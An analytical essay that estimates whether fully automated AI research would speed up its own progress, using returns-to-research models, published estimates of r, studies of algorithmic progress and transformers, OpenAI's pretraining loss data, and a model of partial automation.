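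## The returns to research that acceleration requires

In the AI Futures Model, takeoff speeds up by itself only if AI gets better at research faster than ideas get harder to find. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked much the same question, whether an AI that reinvests its gains in further self-improvement would improve faster and faster. He looked for evidence in chess programs, human evolution and economic growth, and concluded that an intelligence explosion would last "months or years, or days or seconds", according to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

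That range is too wide to be very useful. Researchers have since applied a simple model from the economics of innovation, which gives an exact condition for acceleration, and have looked for data on whether AI research meets that condition.

### Ideas get harder to find

In most fields, steady progress takes more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues cite computer hardware, agriculture and drug development as examples, based on a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed Bloom's data for the whole US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew about 1.4% a year and research effort about 5.2%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.27, so each doubling of research effort went with roughly a quarter of a doubling in productivity. Bloom's method gave 0.32.

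This ratio, called the returns to research (r), is the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At an r of 0.32, cumulative research effort has to grow almost ninefold for productivity to double once.

Erdil and colleagues doubt that the data can support such a precise figure. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 years of observations are only as informative as about three for estimating how each affects progress. The researchers could not rule out, by the usual statistical standard, that research effort had no effect on productivity. An r of about 0.3 is still a sensible estimate for people who have other reasons to believe that research matters, as most do. But the estimates for AI also come mostly from comparing two quantities that grew at the same time.

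### The condition for acceleration

Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour, in units of one human researcher. Chan and colleagues use this equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. Dividing both sides by A turns it into a proportional growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

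The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among more people. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β if labour stays the same.

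While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Software can then grow at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E. Since r equals λ/β, dividing A's growth rate by E's gives a quick estimate of r.

Full automation makes E depend on A. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

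growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. What happens next depends on which exponent is larger:

- If λ is greater than β, r is above 1. Each doubling of software adds more to the research effort than the extra difficulty takes away, and progress accelerates.
- If λ equals β, r is exactly 1 and software keeps doubling at regular intervals.
- If λ is less than β, r is below 1. Software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

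With Bloom's figures for the US economy (λ = 1 and β = 3.1), each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 19 months and the third nearly seven years. For an automated workforce to accelerate progress, AI research therefore has to give much better returns than research in the economy as a whole.

Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its physical and computational limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

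### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues work through an example using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The estimates average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The exponents differ by 0.39, so each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

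For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. The following ones take 3.4 months, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. The growth rate needs 8.5 doublings to increase tenfold. Rounding up to nine, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then software is 512 times as good as at the start, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

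If the series continued forever, all the remaining doublings would fit into less than two more months. Chan and colleagues say that the equation stops holding well before that, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and chip speed is limited. The doublings in the first 17 months are more plausible than the later ones, but the last few of them already take less than a month each.

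The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.36. The difference between the exponents would shrink to 0.14, and each doubling would take 91% as long as the last instead of 76%. The growth rate would then take 24 doublings to increase tenfold, or about 44 months by the same method.

It would also take a 17-million-fold improvement in software, compared with 512-fold in the original example. A low λ therefore makes software more likely to approach its limits before progress gets very fast.

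The data give a much less precise estimate of λ than of r. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues give a 90% interval for r of 0.8 to 2.4, while their interval for λ is 0.3 to 6. The same ratio of growth rates can come from a fast-growing field where difficulty rises steeply or a slow-growing one where it rises mildly. So even someone who is confident that r is above 1 should be unsure whether the acceleration would take one year or several.

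The λ of 1.40 is itself suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. For that to happen, researchers would have to help each other more than they got in each other's way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli assumes that λ is at most 1.

### The size of the automated workforce

The unrealistic λ matters even more once the number of researchers jumps. Chan and colleagues base their figure of at least millions of automated researchers on OpenAI. They think the computing power it has for running models could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research skills, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If that is one researcher's working day, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either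 direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

Besides assuming today's running costs, the estimate assigns all of that computing power to research and leaves none for customers.

Suppose automation replaced 5,000 people with the equivalent of 20 million, a 4,000-fold increase. Without any other bottleneck, a λ of 0.3 would make progress 12 times as fast, and a λ of 0.5 would make it 63 times as fast. A λ of 1.40 would make it about 110,000 times as fast, and software that used to double every 4.5 months would double every two minutes.

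Chan and colleagues avoid this absurdity by starting their example at today's pace, as though full automation brought no immediate speed-up. Their figure of 17 months is therefore based on a starting pace that is too slow and a later acceleration that is probably too fast. They also warn that economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year.

### Estimates of r for software

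An earlier report from Forethought, published in March 2025, made the main empirical case that r is above 1. The larger automated workforce would first bring a large one-off speed-up. Whether progress kept accelerating after that would depend on whether software had been improving faster than research effort had been growing. If it had, each doubling of effort would have produced more than one doubling of software, and an automated workforce would grow fast enough to more than offset diminishing returns.

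The rate of improvement varies a great deal with what one measures. Forethought collected these doubling times for efficiency:

| Area | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training | 16 months |
| Image recognition, running | 15 months |
| Machine translation, training | 4 to 6 months |
| The board game Go, training | 4 months |
| The video game Dota, training | 25 days |
| Language models, training | 8 months |
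| Language models, cost of running | 3.6 months |

The last figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, while the eight-month figure leaves out improvements made after a model's main training. Forethought therefore settled on about six months for both training and running language models.

Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading AI companies have recently doubled about every 9.7 months. If efficiency doubles every six months, dividing 9.7 by six gives an r of about 1.6. The eight-month figure would lower r to 1.2, and the 3.6-month figure would raise it to 2.7. All three values are above 1, but r more than doubles depending on the measure of progress used.

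The published estimates differ in both what they count as software progress and what they count as research:

| Estimate | Central r | Range | Software progress | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Efficiency of a chess program | Tests run on the program |
| Forethought, March 2025 | none | 1–4 | Efficiency in several fields | Number of researchers |
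| Forethought, August 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Vision training efficiency, with adjustments | Number of researchers |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Training efficiency | Authors of papers |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Training efficiency | Authors of papers |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Mainly the efficiency of running models | Staff at AI companies |

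The ranges are of different kinds. Ho and Whitfill's are 90% intervals, and those for chess and from Tadepalli are 95% intervals. Both of Forethought's are closer to the range its authors think reasonable. Ho and Whitfill also have an estimate for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71.

Chess has the best data and the lowest central estimate. Erdil and colleagues used data from 2013 to 2024 on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used its playing strength to work out how much less computation each version needed to match an earlier one, which gave them 255 data points. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day on the project's testing platform.

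Stockfish became 55% more efficient a year while testing grew by 23% a year. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but fitting the full model to the data gives 0.83. Dividing the growth rates is reliable only when software efficiency and effort have both grown exponentially for long enough to settle into a steady relationship, which had not happened with Stockfish. Its efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

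If the shortcut overstated r as badly for language models, the true value would be well below 1, rather than the 1.89 Ho and Whitfill estimated. There is too little data to check whether it did. For vision, reinforcement learning and two other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement per field, which they combined with very broad starting assumptions. Their fitted values were close to the shortcut's, with 1.44 against 1.45 for vision.

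However, chess is a poor guide to what automated researchers could do. The number of tests measures experiments, so 0.83 describes the returns to more testing, not to more or better thinking. The chess estimate also doesn't rule out an r above 1, since its interval reaches 1.12.

The size of an automated workforce depends on how much computation it takes to run a model, not to train one. Tadepalli comes closest to measuring software progress in running models. His main source estimates how quickly the computation needed to reach a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen, excluding gains from better hardware. That rate alone would give an r of about 1.36, but it comes from a few open models over a short period, so he averages it with three estimates of training efficiency and gets 1.07. Each doubling of research effort would then make AI 2.1 times as efficient,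 barely more than the doubling that steady progress requires.

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence that progress would accelerate after full automation. But the estimates are not all independent, because several draw on the same research about computer vision. Only the interval for language models and Forethought's March range, which starts at 1, exclude values below 1.

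### What the estimates measure badly

Counting authors is a rough way to measure research labour. Language-model researchers use ideas from computer vision, so counting only papers about language leaves out people who contributed. This biases the estimate of r if the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow, new field often grows much faster than the wider one, because it starts with almost no researchers. Counting only the narrow field would then exaggerate the growth in effort and make the estimate of r too low. Chan and colleagues note that drawing the boundary in the wrong place could also make the estimate too high.

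Gains in training efficiency are hard to convert into a number of extra researchers. A company can run twice as many copies of an AI if each copy takes half as much computation to run. But if training takes half as much computation, the company can train a better AI on the same chips, and someone has to estimate how many extra researchers that improvement is worth.

The r needed for acceleration depends on that decision. If each doubling of training efficiency multiplies the effective workforce by 2^x instead of by 2, progress accelerates when r is above 1/x. According to Forethought, standard scaling research implies that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the compute needed to run a model by a factor of two to four. A company that used the gain only to run more copies would therefore have an x between 0.5 and 1, and the r it needed would be between 1 and 2. Forethought thinks that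 using each doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable AI is worth about two doublings of the workforce, in which case an r above 0.5 is enough.

Nobody has good evidence on how far more researchers can substitute for more able ones. As Tadepalli points out, the usual model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which is hard to believe. If ability matters more than the model allows, smarter AI is worth more than extra copies, and the estimates based on copies are too low.

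Growth in computing power probably biases the estimates in the other direction. Researchers have had more chips every year, which has let them run more experiments and find methods that help only in very large training runs. The estimates attribute all of the resulting progress to research labour. In a software intelligence explosion the number of chips is fixed, so r would be lower than the historical figures suggest.

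The August report from Forethought tries to correct for several of these problems at once. It starts from an estimate for computer vision and adjusts it in five steps:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
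| Researchers no longer get larger training runs to find new methods for | 1.7 |
| Software is closer to its limits by the time AI takes over research | 1.2 |

The corrections are much larger than the amount by which the result exceeds 1. In the first step, Forethought doubles r as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would lower the result to about 1.0, and using 2.5 would raise it to 1.5. The fourth step relies on an OpenAI estimate that image-recognition efficiency doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, compared with nine months in Epoch's data.

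An r of 1.2 is therefore a reasonable guess, but the evidence could easily support a value on either side of 1. Forethought also treats the estimate as uncertain, giving about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought put these uncertainties into a simulation of what happens once AI can do all AI research. At the start, 30 equally capable AI systems replace each human researcher, and each thinks 30 times as fast. Chips stay fixed. The simulation draws four numbers at random:

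| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect on speed of adding researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The last input serves as λ, reduced because thinking is only part of what research requires. If it takes its median value of 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress about 1.23 times as fast. The value of r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit.

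To estimate the immediate speed-up, Forethought compared several methods, some borrowed from AI 2027. Five researchers' survey answers implied a speed-up of 10 times when they were asked about the total and 28 times when asked about each source separately. A simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

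The results are expressed in years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Forethought assumes that software has supplied half of that progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to the model behind the first ChatGPT, and another three to get from that model to o3, which was trained to reason at length. In these simulations, AI that already matches expert researchers improves by a similar amount.

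Much of the 57% comes from the immediate speed-up rather than from later acceleration. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software progress to be six times as fast as before, and about 60% of the immediate speed-ups in the simulation's range are at least that large. When all four inputs are at their medians, the feedback loop adds little, because the first doublings each take 97% as long as the one before, and r soon falls below 1.

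The extreme results do need acceleration. Fitting ten years of progress into four months requires software progress 60 times as fast as before, almost twice the largest immediate speed-up, so every run in that 12% must have accelerated a good deal after full automation. These runs need a high r and software that starts far from its limits, and Forethought calls its figures for those limits particularly uncertain.

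Forethought also tried two variations. The first allowed for the time it takes to retrain each new AI, which hardly changed the results. In the second, AI took over research gradually, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, probably because this variation also assumed higher returns and more room for improvement.

These forecasts are less dramatic than AI 2027's. Forethought roughly calculates about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median. It thinks that fitting 30 years of progress into one year would require either an implausibly large gain in efficiency or a major new paradigm. But it considers three years of progress in one more likely than not, and that would require only continued improvement of the present kind. Erdil is more sceptical. In 2025, he and Barnett doubted that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold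 improvement in algorithms.

Takeoff could be fast even if r is below 1. With the exponents from the chess study (λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48), each doubling takes 6% longer than the last. If full automation first made software progress eight times as fast, the first doubling would take about 17 days instead of 4.5 months. Ten doublings, which would make software about a thousand times better, would take a little over seven months, compared with nearly four years at today's pace. Progress would slow down throughout, so this would not be a software intelligence explosion.

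## How much improvement is possible without a new architecture

The estimates of r in the last section treat software progress as a single quantity, regardless of what produced it. More researchers could probably find more small refinements if past progress came from hundreds of them, but if it came mostly from one exceptional idea, a much larger workforce might spend years improving that idea for little gain.

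Developers can improve a language model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text, by changing the data, the architecture or the training recipe. The architecture is the layout of the network, and the recipe covers choices such as how far to adjust the network's numbers at each step. Post-training then makes the model useful, increasingly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers can also make a finished model cheaper to run or give it better tools, such as software that lets it test the code it writes.

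### What the transformer contributed

The Epoch study behind the eight-month doubling time estimated that training efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigates which inventions produced that gain.

They began with ablations, in which researchers swap one component of a modern network for its older equivalent and measure how much more computation the network then needs to reach the same prediction error. They tested five components on a small transformer, including the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's numbers) and the method for representing each token's position in the text. Most of the improvements, taken alone, made training less than twice as efficient. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM to the transformer, made it 7.9 times as efficient.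 Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

Published estimates for things they did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, which is still almost 300 times too small.

Most of the missing factor seems to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each family. The transformers' error fell more steeply as compute grew, so their efficiency advantage over LSTMs widened from 7.9-fold at one level of error to 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolating the fits gives an advantage of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, even for an early-style transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels. But a transformer without four of the later refinements improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one, so those refinements multiplied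 efficiency by a roughly constant factor.

One other gain, from better balancing network size and training data, grew with scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on larger networks and relatively little on more data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that network size and the amount of data should grow in equal proportion.

| Source of progress | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of all doublings |
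|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of network size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Epoch's. Better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation could explain the difference.

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study, since GPT-3 was already thousands of times larger than any network in it. A small error in the LSTMs' slope would greatly change the 352 figure. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the better balance still accounted for most of the gain. Developers have also spent years learning to scale transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, which might do better with as much work.

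### Fixed compute and fixed architecture

An invention that helps more at larger scales keeps producing apparent progress long after its discovery. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers with the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to a simpler transformer. Nobody has discovered anything new, so anyone who estimated r from the LSTM comparison would wrongly credit researchers with all of that growth. The growth would also stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

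The effect on r could be large. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress made training runs of 10^16 FLOP, which are tiny by current standards, perhaps 20 times more efficient. That is 4.3 doublings, compared with 14.4 for a 22,000-fold gain. If the same research effort had produced only 4.3 doublings, Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 0.6.

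This is too pessimistic for a software intelligence explosion, in which compute would be fixed but enormous. With that much compute, a discovery like the transformer would immediately give its several-hundredfold gain. Fixed compute removes only the gains from applying old discoveries at new scales. But if researchers never find another such architecture, the largest source of past progress is also lost.

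In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson agrees that inventions of this kind make an explosion less likely, but argues that the effect is probably small. He thinks AI companies compare each new method with the one they were using a few months earlier. If training compute grows about fourfold a year, as it has for notable models, it grows only 1.6-fold in four months, which hardly distorts the comparison.

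Davidson is guessing about how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data. His argument applies less to the published estimates of r, which are based on comparisons of public models over many years. Forethought's estimate does correct for this problem, and the correction lowers r from 3 to 1.7.

### What people have got out of transformers

Gains from better data are largely missing from Gundlach's total, and they may be the main source of progress within a single architecture. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took one openly published training recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models with combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared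 with 3.7 times for six years of better recipes.

The data improved partly because there was more of it. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about nine billion tokens. Researchers drew later collections from the whole web and trained programs to predict which pages would help a model most.

The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or one doubling every 13 months. The nine-month doubling that Cunningham and colleagues report also happened within one broad architecture, since their baseline, GPT-2, is a transformer. Neither figure depends on growing compute. If research staff double every 9.7 months, as Tadepalli estimates, the 13-month doubling implies an r of about 0.7 and the nine-month doubling implies about 1.1.

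These are rough figures for small models, but they are much more favourable to an explosion than the 2.6-fold gain left over in Gundlach's study. Improving a transformer seems to give returns near the threshold for acceleration, even without counting post-training.

It is harder to judge whether automated researchers could keep this up. Patel and Han repeat an observation by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that much of the past work on data was suitable for automation. A researcher trains a model on each of two datasets and sees which model does better. But filtering internet data can help only so much, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Text written by models might fill the gap, but Patel and Han did not test this. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough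 capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

The 3.7-fold figure probably understates the value of better architectures. Patel and Han argue that much architectural research made larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping the calculations from breaking down, and did less to make runs of a given size more efficient. Enabling larger runs matters less in a software intelligence explosion, because the developer would not be getting more chips.

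### Gains after pretraining

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, meaning that their underlying networks predicted text about equally well. Yet *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o a capability score of 127 and o3 a score of 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Estimates of pretraining efficiency don't measure this sort of progress.

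Some of this improvement required more compute, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began rising faster at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers were also doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more compute per answer, so the causes are hard to separate. One of Epoch's measures, based on a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but made models substantially more expensive to run.

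If the number of chips is fixed and a model uses ten times as much computation on each problem, the company can run only a tenth as many copies. The gain in ability may still be worth the loss of copies, but a pure improvement in software would not require that tradeoff.

More efficient inference involves no such trade, because it lets more copies of the model run on the same chips. Some of these gains don't appear in counts of arithmetic operations. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges a transformer's calculations so that chips finish the same number of operations sooner.

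Forethought raises its estimate of r to account for post-training, but warns that the returns to post-training may diminish sharply if the underlying model stops improving. Post-training can therefore substantially raise the published estimates of r, but nobody knows how long it could make up for a lack of improvement in the architecture.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

Pretraining at the leading companies has been much harder to study because they rarely publish their results. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety limits.

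The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. It is the average of −ln(p) over all the tokens in a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero.

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical p rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

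Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The scores fit two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before then and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

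If effective compute had grown steadily, progress should have slowed, because power-law curves flatten as the remaining error shrinks. Taken at face value, the bend means effective compute began to grow much faster.

But 2026 may have been a year of catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all the progress then came from post-training and reasoning. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare compute. If so, the old slope was unusually flat and the new one is unusually steep. The two fitted lines together give an average fall of about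 0.047 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, only twice the old rate.

This explanation is plausible, and it implies that the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

Larger training runs could also explain part of the fall, since a loss curve doesn't show whether an improvement came from more compute or better methods. Evidence from Anthropic favours better methods. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Yet an unreleased Anthropic model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors.

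The bend might partly be an artefact, a possibility the philosopher Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, it also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can affect the scores. And because the test consists of code, training on more code would improve a model's score more than its performance on other tasks.

Broader measures of capability show no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) when he published Anthropic's curve.

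The safest conclusion, which Raschka (2026) drew in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is that ordinary pretraining still had a lot of room for improvement in 2026. The data are much weaker evidence that AI has started to accelerate its own development, and they do not show how much the architecture changed over the same period.

### How far software is from its limits

Forethought estimates the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI with people. It estimates that a human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, and guesses that the first AI able to automate all AI research will take 10^28 FLOP to train. Such an AI would learn 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Forethought widens this figure to a range of 100 to 1,000,000 times.

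People are not ideal learners either, so Forethought lists ways to improve on human learning:

| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Far more data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 |
| Study only what is relevant to AI research | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3 to 100 |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 |
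| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 |

The largest item depends on the 2022 rule for balancing network size and data, which is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. It is severely undertrained by that rule, though nobody knows whether a rule for transformers applies to brains.

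The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowers the top figure to 10 because some of them may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people raises the range to between 6 and 16. Forethought admits that this involves a lot of guesswork, and that the largest historical gain it knows of was two orders of magnitude in three years.

The room for improvement depends on how much compute it takes to train the first AI that can automate research. If 10^26 FLOP were enough, the gap to human learning efficiency would be two orders of magnitude instead of four. The intelligence explosion would start sooner, but efficiency could improve less during it.

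An acceleration would also end well before software reached its limits. If r starts at Forethought's median of 1.2 and declines steadily, as Forethought assumes, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in orders of magnitude. By then efficiency would have risen tenfold if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and about 460-fold if it is 16. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would get past a tenfold improvement, which matches the lower figure.

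These limits apply to any possible software, and the limits for transformers may be much lower. Only the items about relevance and teaching material clearly apply to transformers, and together they allow an improvement of between 9-fold and 3,000-fold. The tenfold acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example required a 512-fold improvement, which is towards the top of that range. Closing the gap with human learning might require a different architecture, and so might most of the other items on the list.

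### If automated researchers find a new paradigm

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that future progress may depend more on new architectures than on refining existing ones. That would limit a software intelligence explosion only if automated researchers could not find those architectures. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one AI has brought to mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027.

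The eleven years that Gundlach and colleagues studied include one architectural change as valuable as the transformer. If such a change takes eleven years at the human pace, the next one would take about 17 months with Forethought's median speed-up of eightfold, and a little over five months with AI 2027's 25-fold speed-up for a superhuman researcher. But one example is very weak evidence, and the next discovery may be harder.

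An idea that helps only at large scale may also be hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues warn that it can look useless in a small experiment. The transformer was easier to recognise, because its advantage and its faster improvement with scale both showed up in networks with fewer than 30 million adjustable numbers.

Chan and colleagues count "novel paradigms in AI" as software advances, alongside better data and more efficient training, so an explosion that led to a new architecture would still count as driven by software. This definition is reasonable, but it makes it easier for the claim that software alone is enough to be true. An explosion could start with transformers and still need something else to continue, much as the one in AI 2027 does.

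Whether such progress would still be continuous depends on the size of the change. People usually describe 2012 to 2023 as a steady trend, even though the field replaced its main architecture partway through. The transformer's estimated advantage at 2017 compute levels, a 77-fold gain, equals almost two years of growth in effective compute at tenfold a year. If a company adopted a gain of that size in a single step, its next model would be a large jump on a chart against time or physical compute, but would still follow the curve on a chart against effective compute.

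That description is useful only if developers can still forecast what the next model will do. After a change like the one from LSTMs to transformers, they can train a series of small networks and fit a new scaling curve. Byrnes's brain-like learner would disrupt forecasting more, because the curves for language models wouldn't apply to it, and he estimates that developers might not have time to fit new ones.

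## When AI does only part of the research

Most estimates of r apply to a world in which AI does all AI research. Before that, AI will do some of the work and people will do the rest, and the human work may limit how fast research progresses. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress.

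It is not clear which research tasks AI will automate last. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concluded that open-ended research was still hard for agents. But the study covered only two papers, and the researchers acknowledge that their well-known position in the debate could have influenced it. In a February 2026 forecast listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa estimated that AI research and development would be 99% automated around 2032. People would still do the remaining 1%, and even that small share could matter a great deal.

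### A company with 100 researchers

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and an AI that can do 90% of research tasks. If every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels, research can speed up at most tenfold, which is the limit raised by critics of AI 2027. Even with unlimited AI labour, the company can only move all 100 people to the remaining tasks, which ten of them used to do.

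Fixed proportions are probably too strict for research. When experiments become easier to run, a team can run more of them for each idea a person has and will usually learn something extra. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input replaces another. The scarcer input limits output if the elasticity is near zero, but plenty of one input can make up for a lack of the other if it is well above one. Nobody has estimated it for the tasks that make up AI research, but Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67.

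At 0.5, Tadepalli's model reduces to a simple formula for research output:

R = 1 ÷ (α²/X + (1 − α)²/L)

Here α (alpha) is the share of tasks that AI can do, L is the number of people, and X is the amount of AI labour, in units of one human researcher. If AI labour is too scarce to cover its share of the tasks, people help with those too, and output is simply L + X. For the company with 100 researchers, the formula gives these amounts of research, again in units of one human researcher:

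| AI labour | AI can do 90% of tasks | AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5,500 | 10,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 505,000 |
| Unlimited | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

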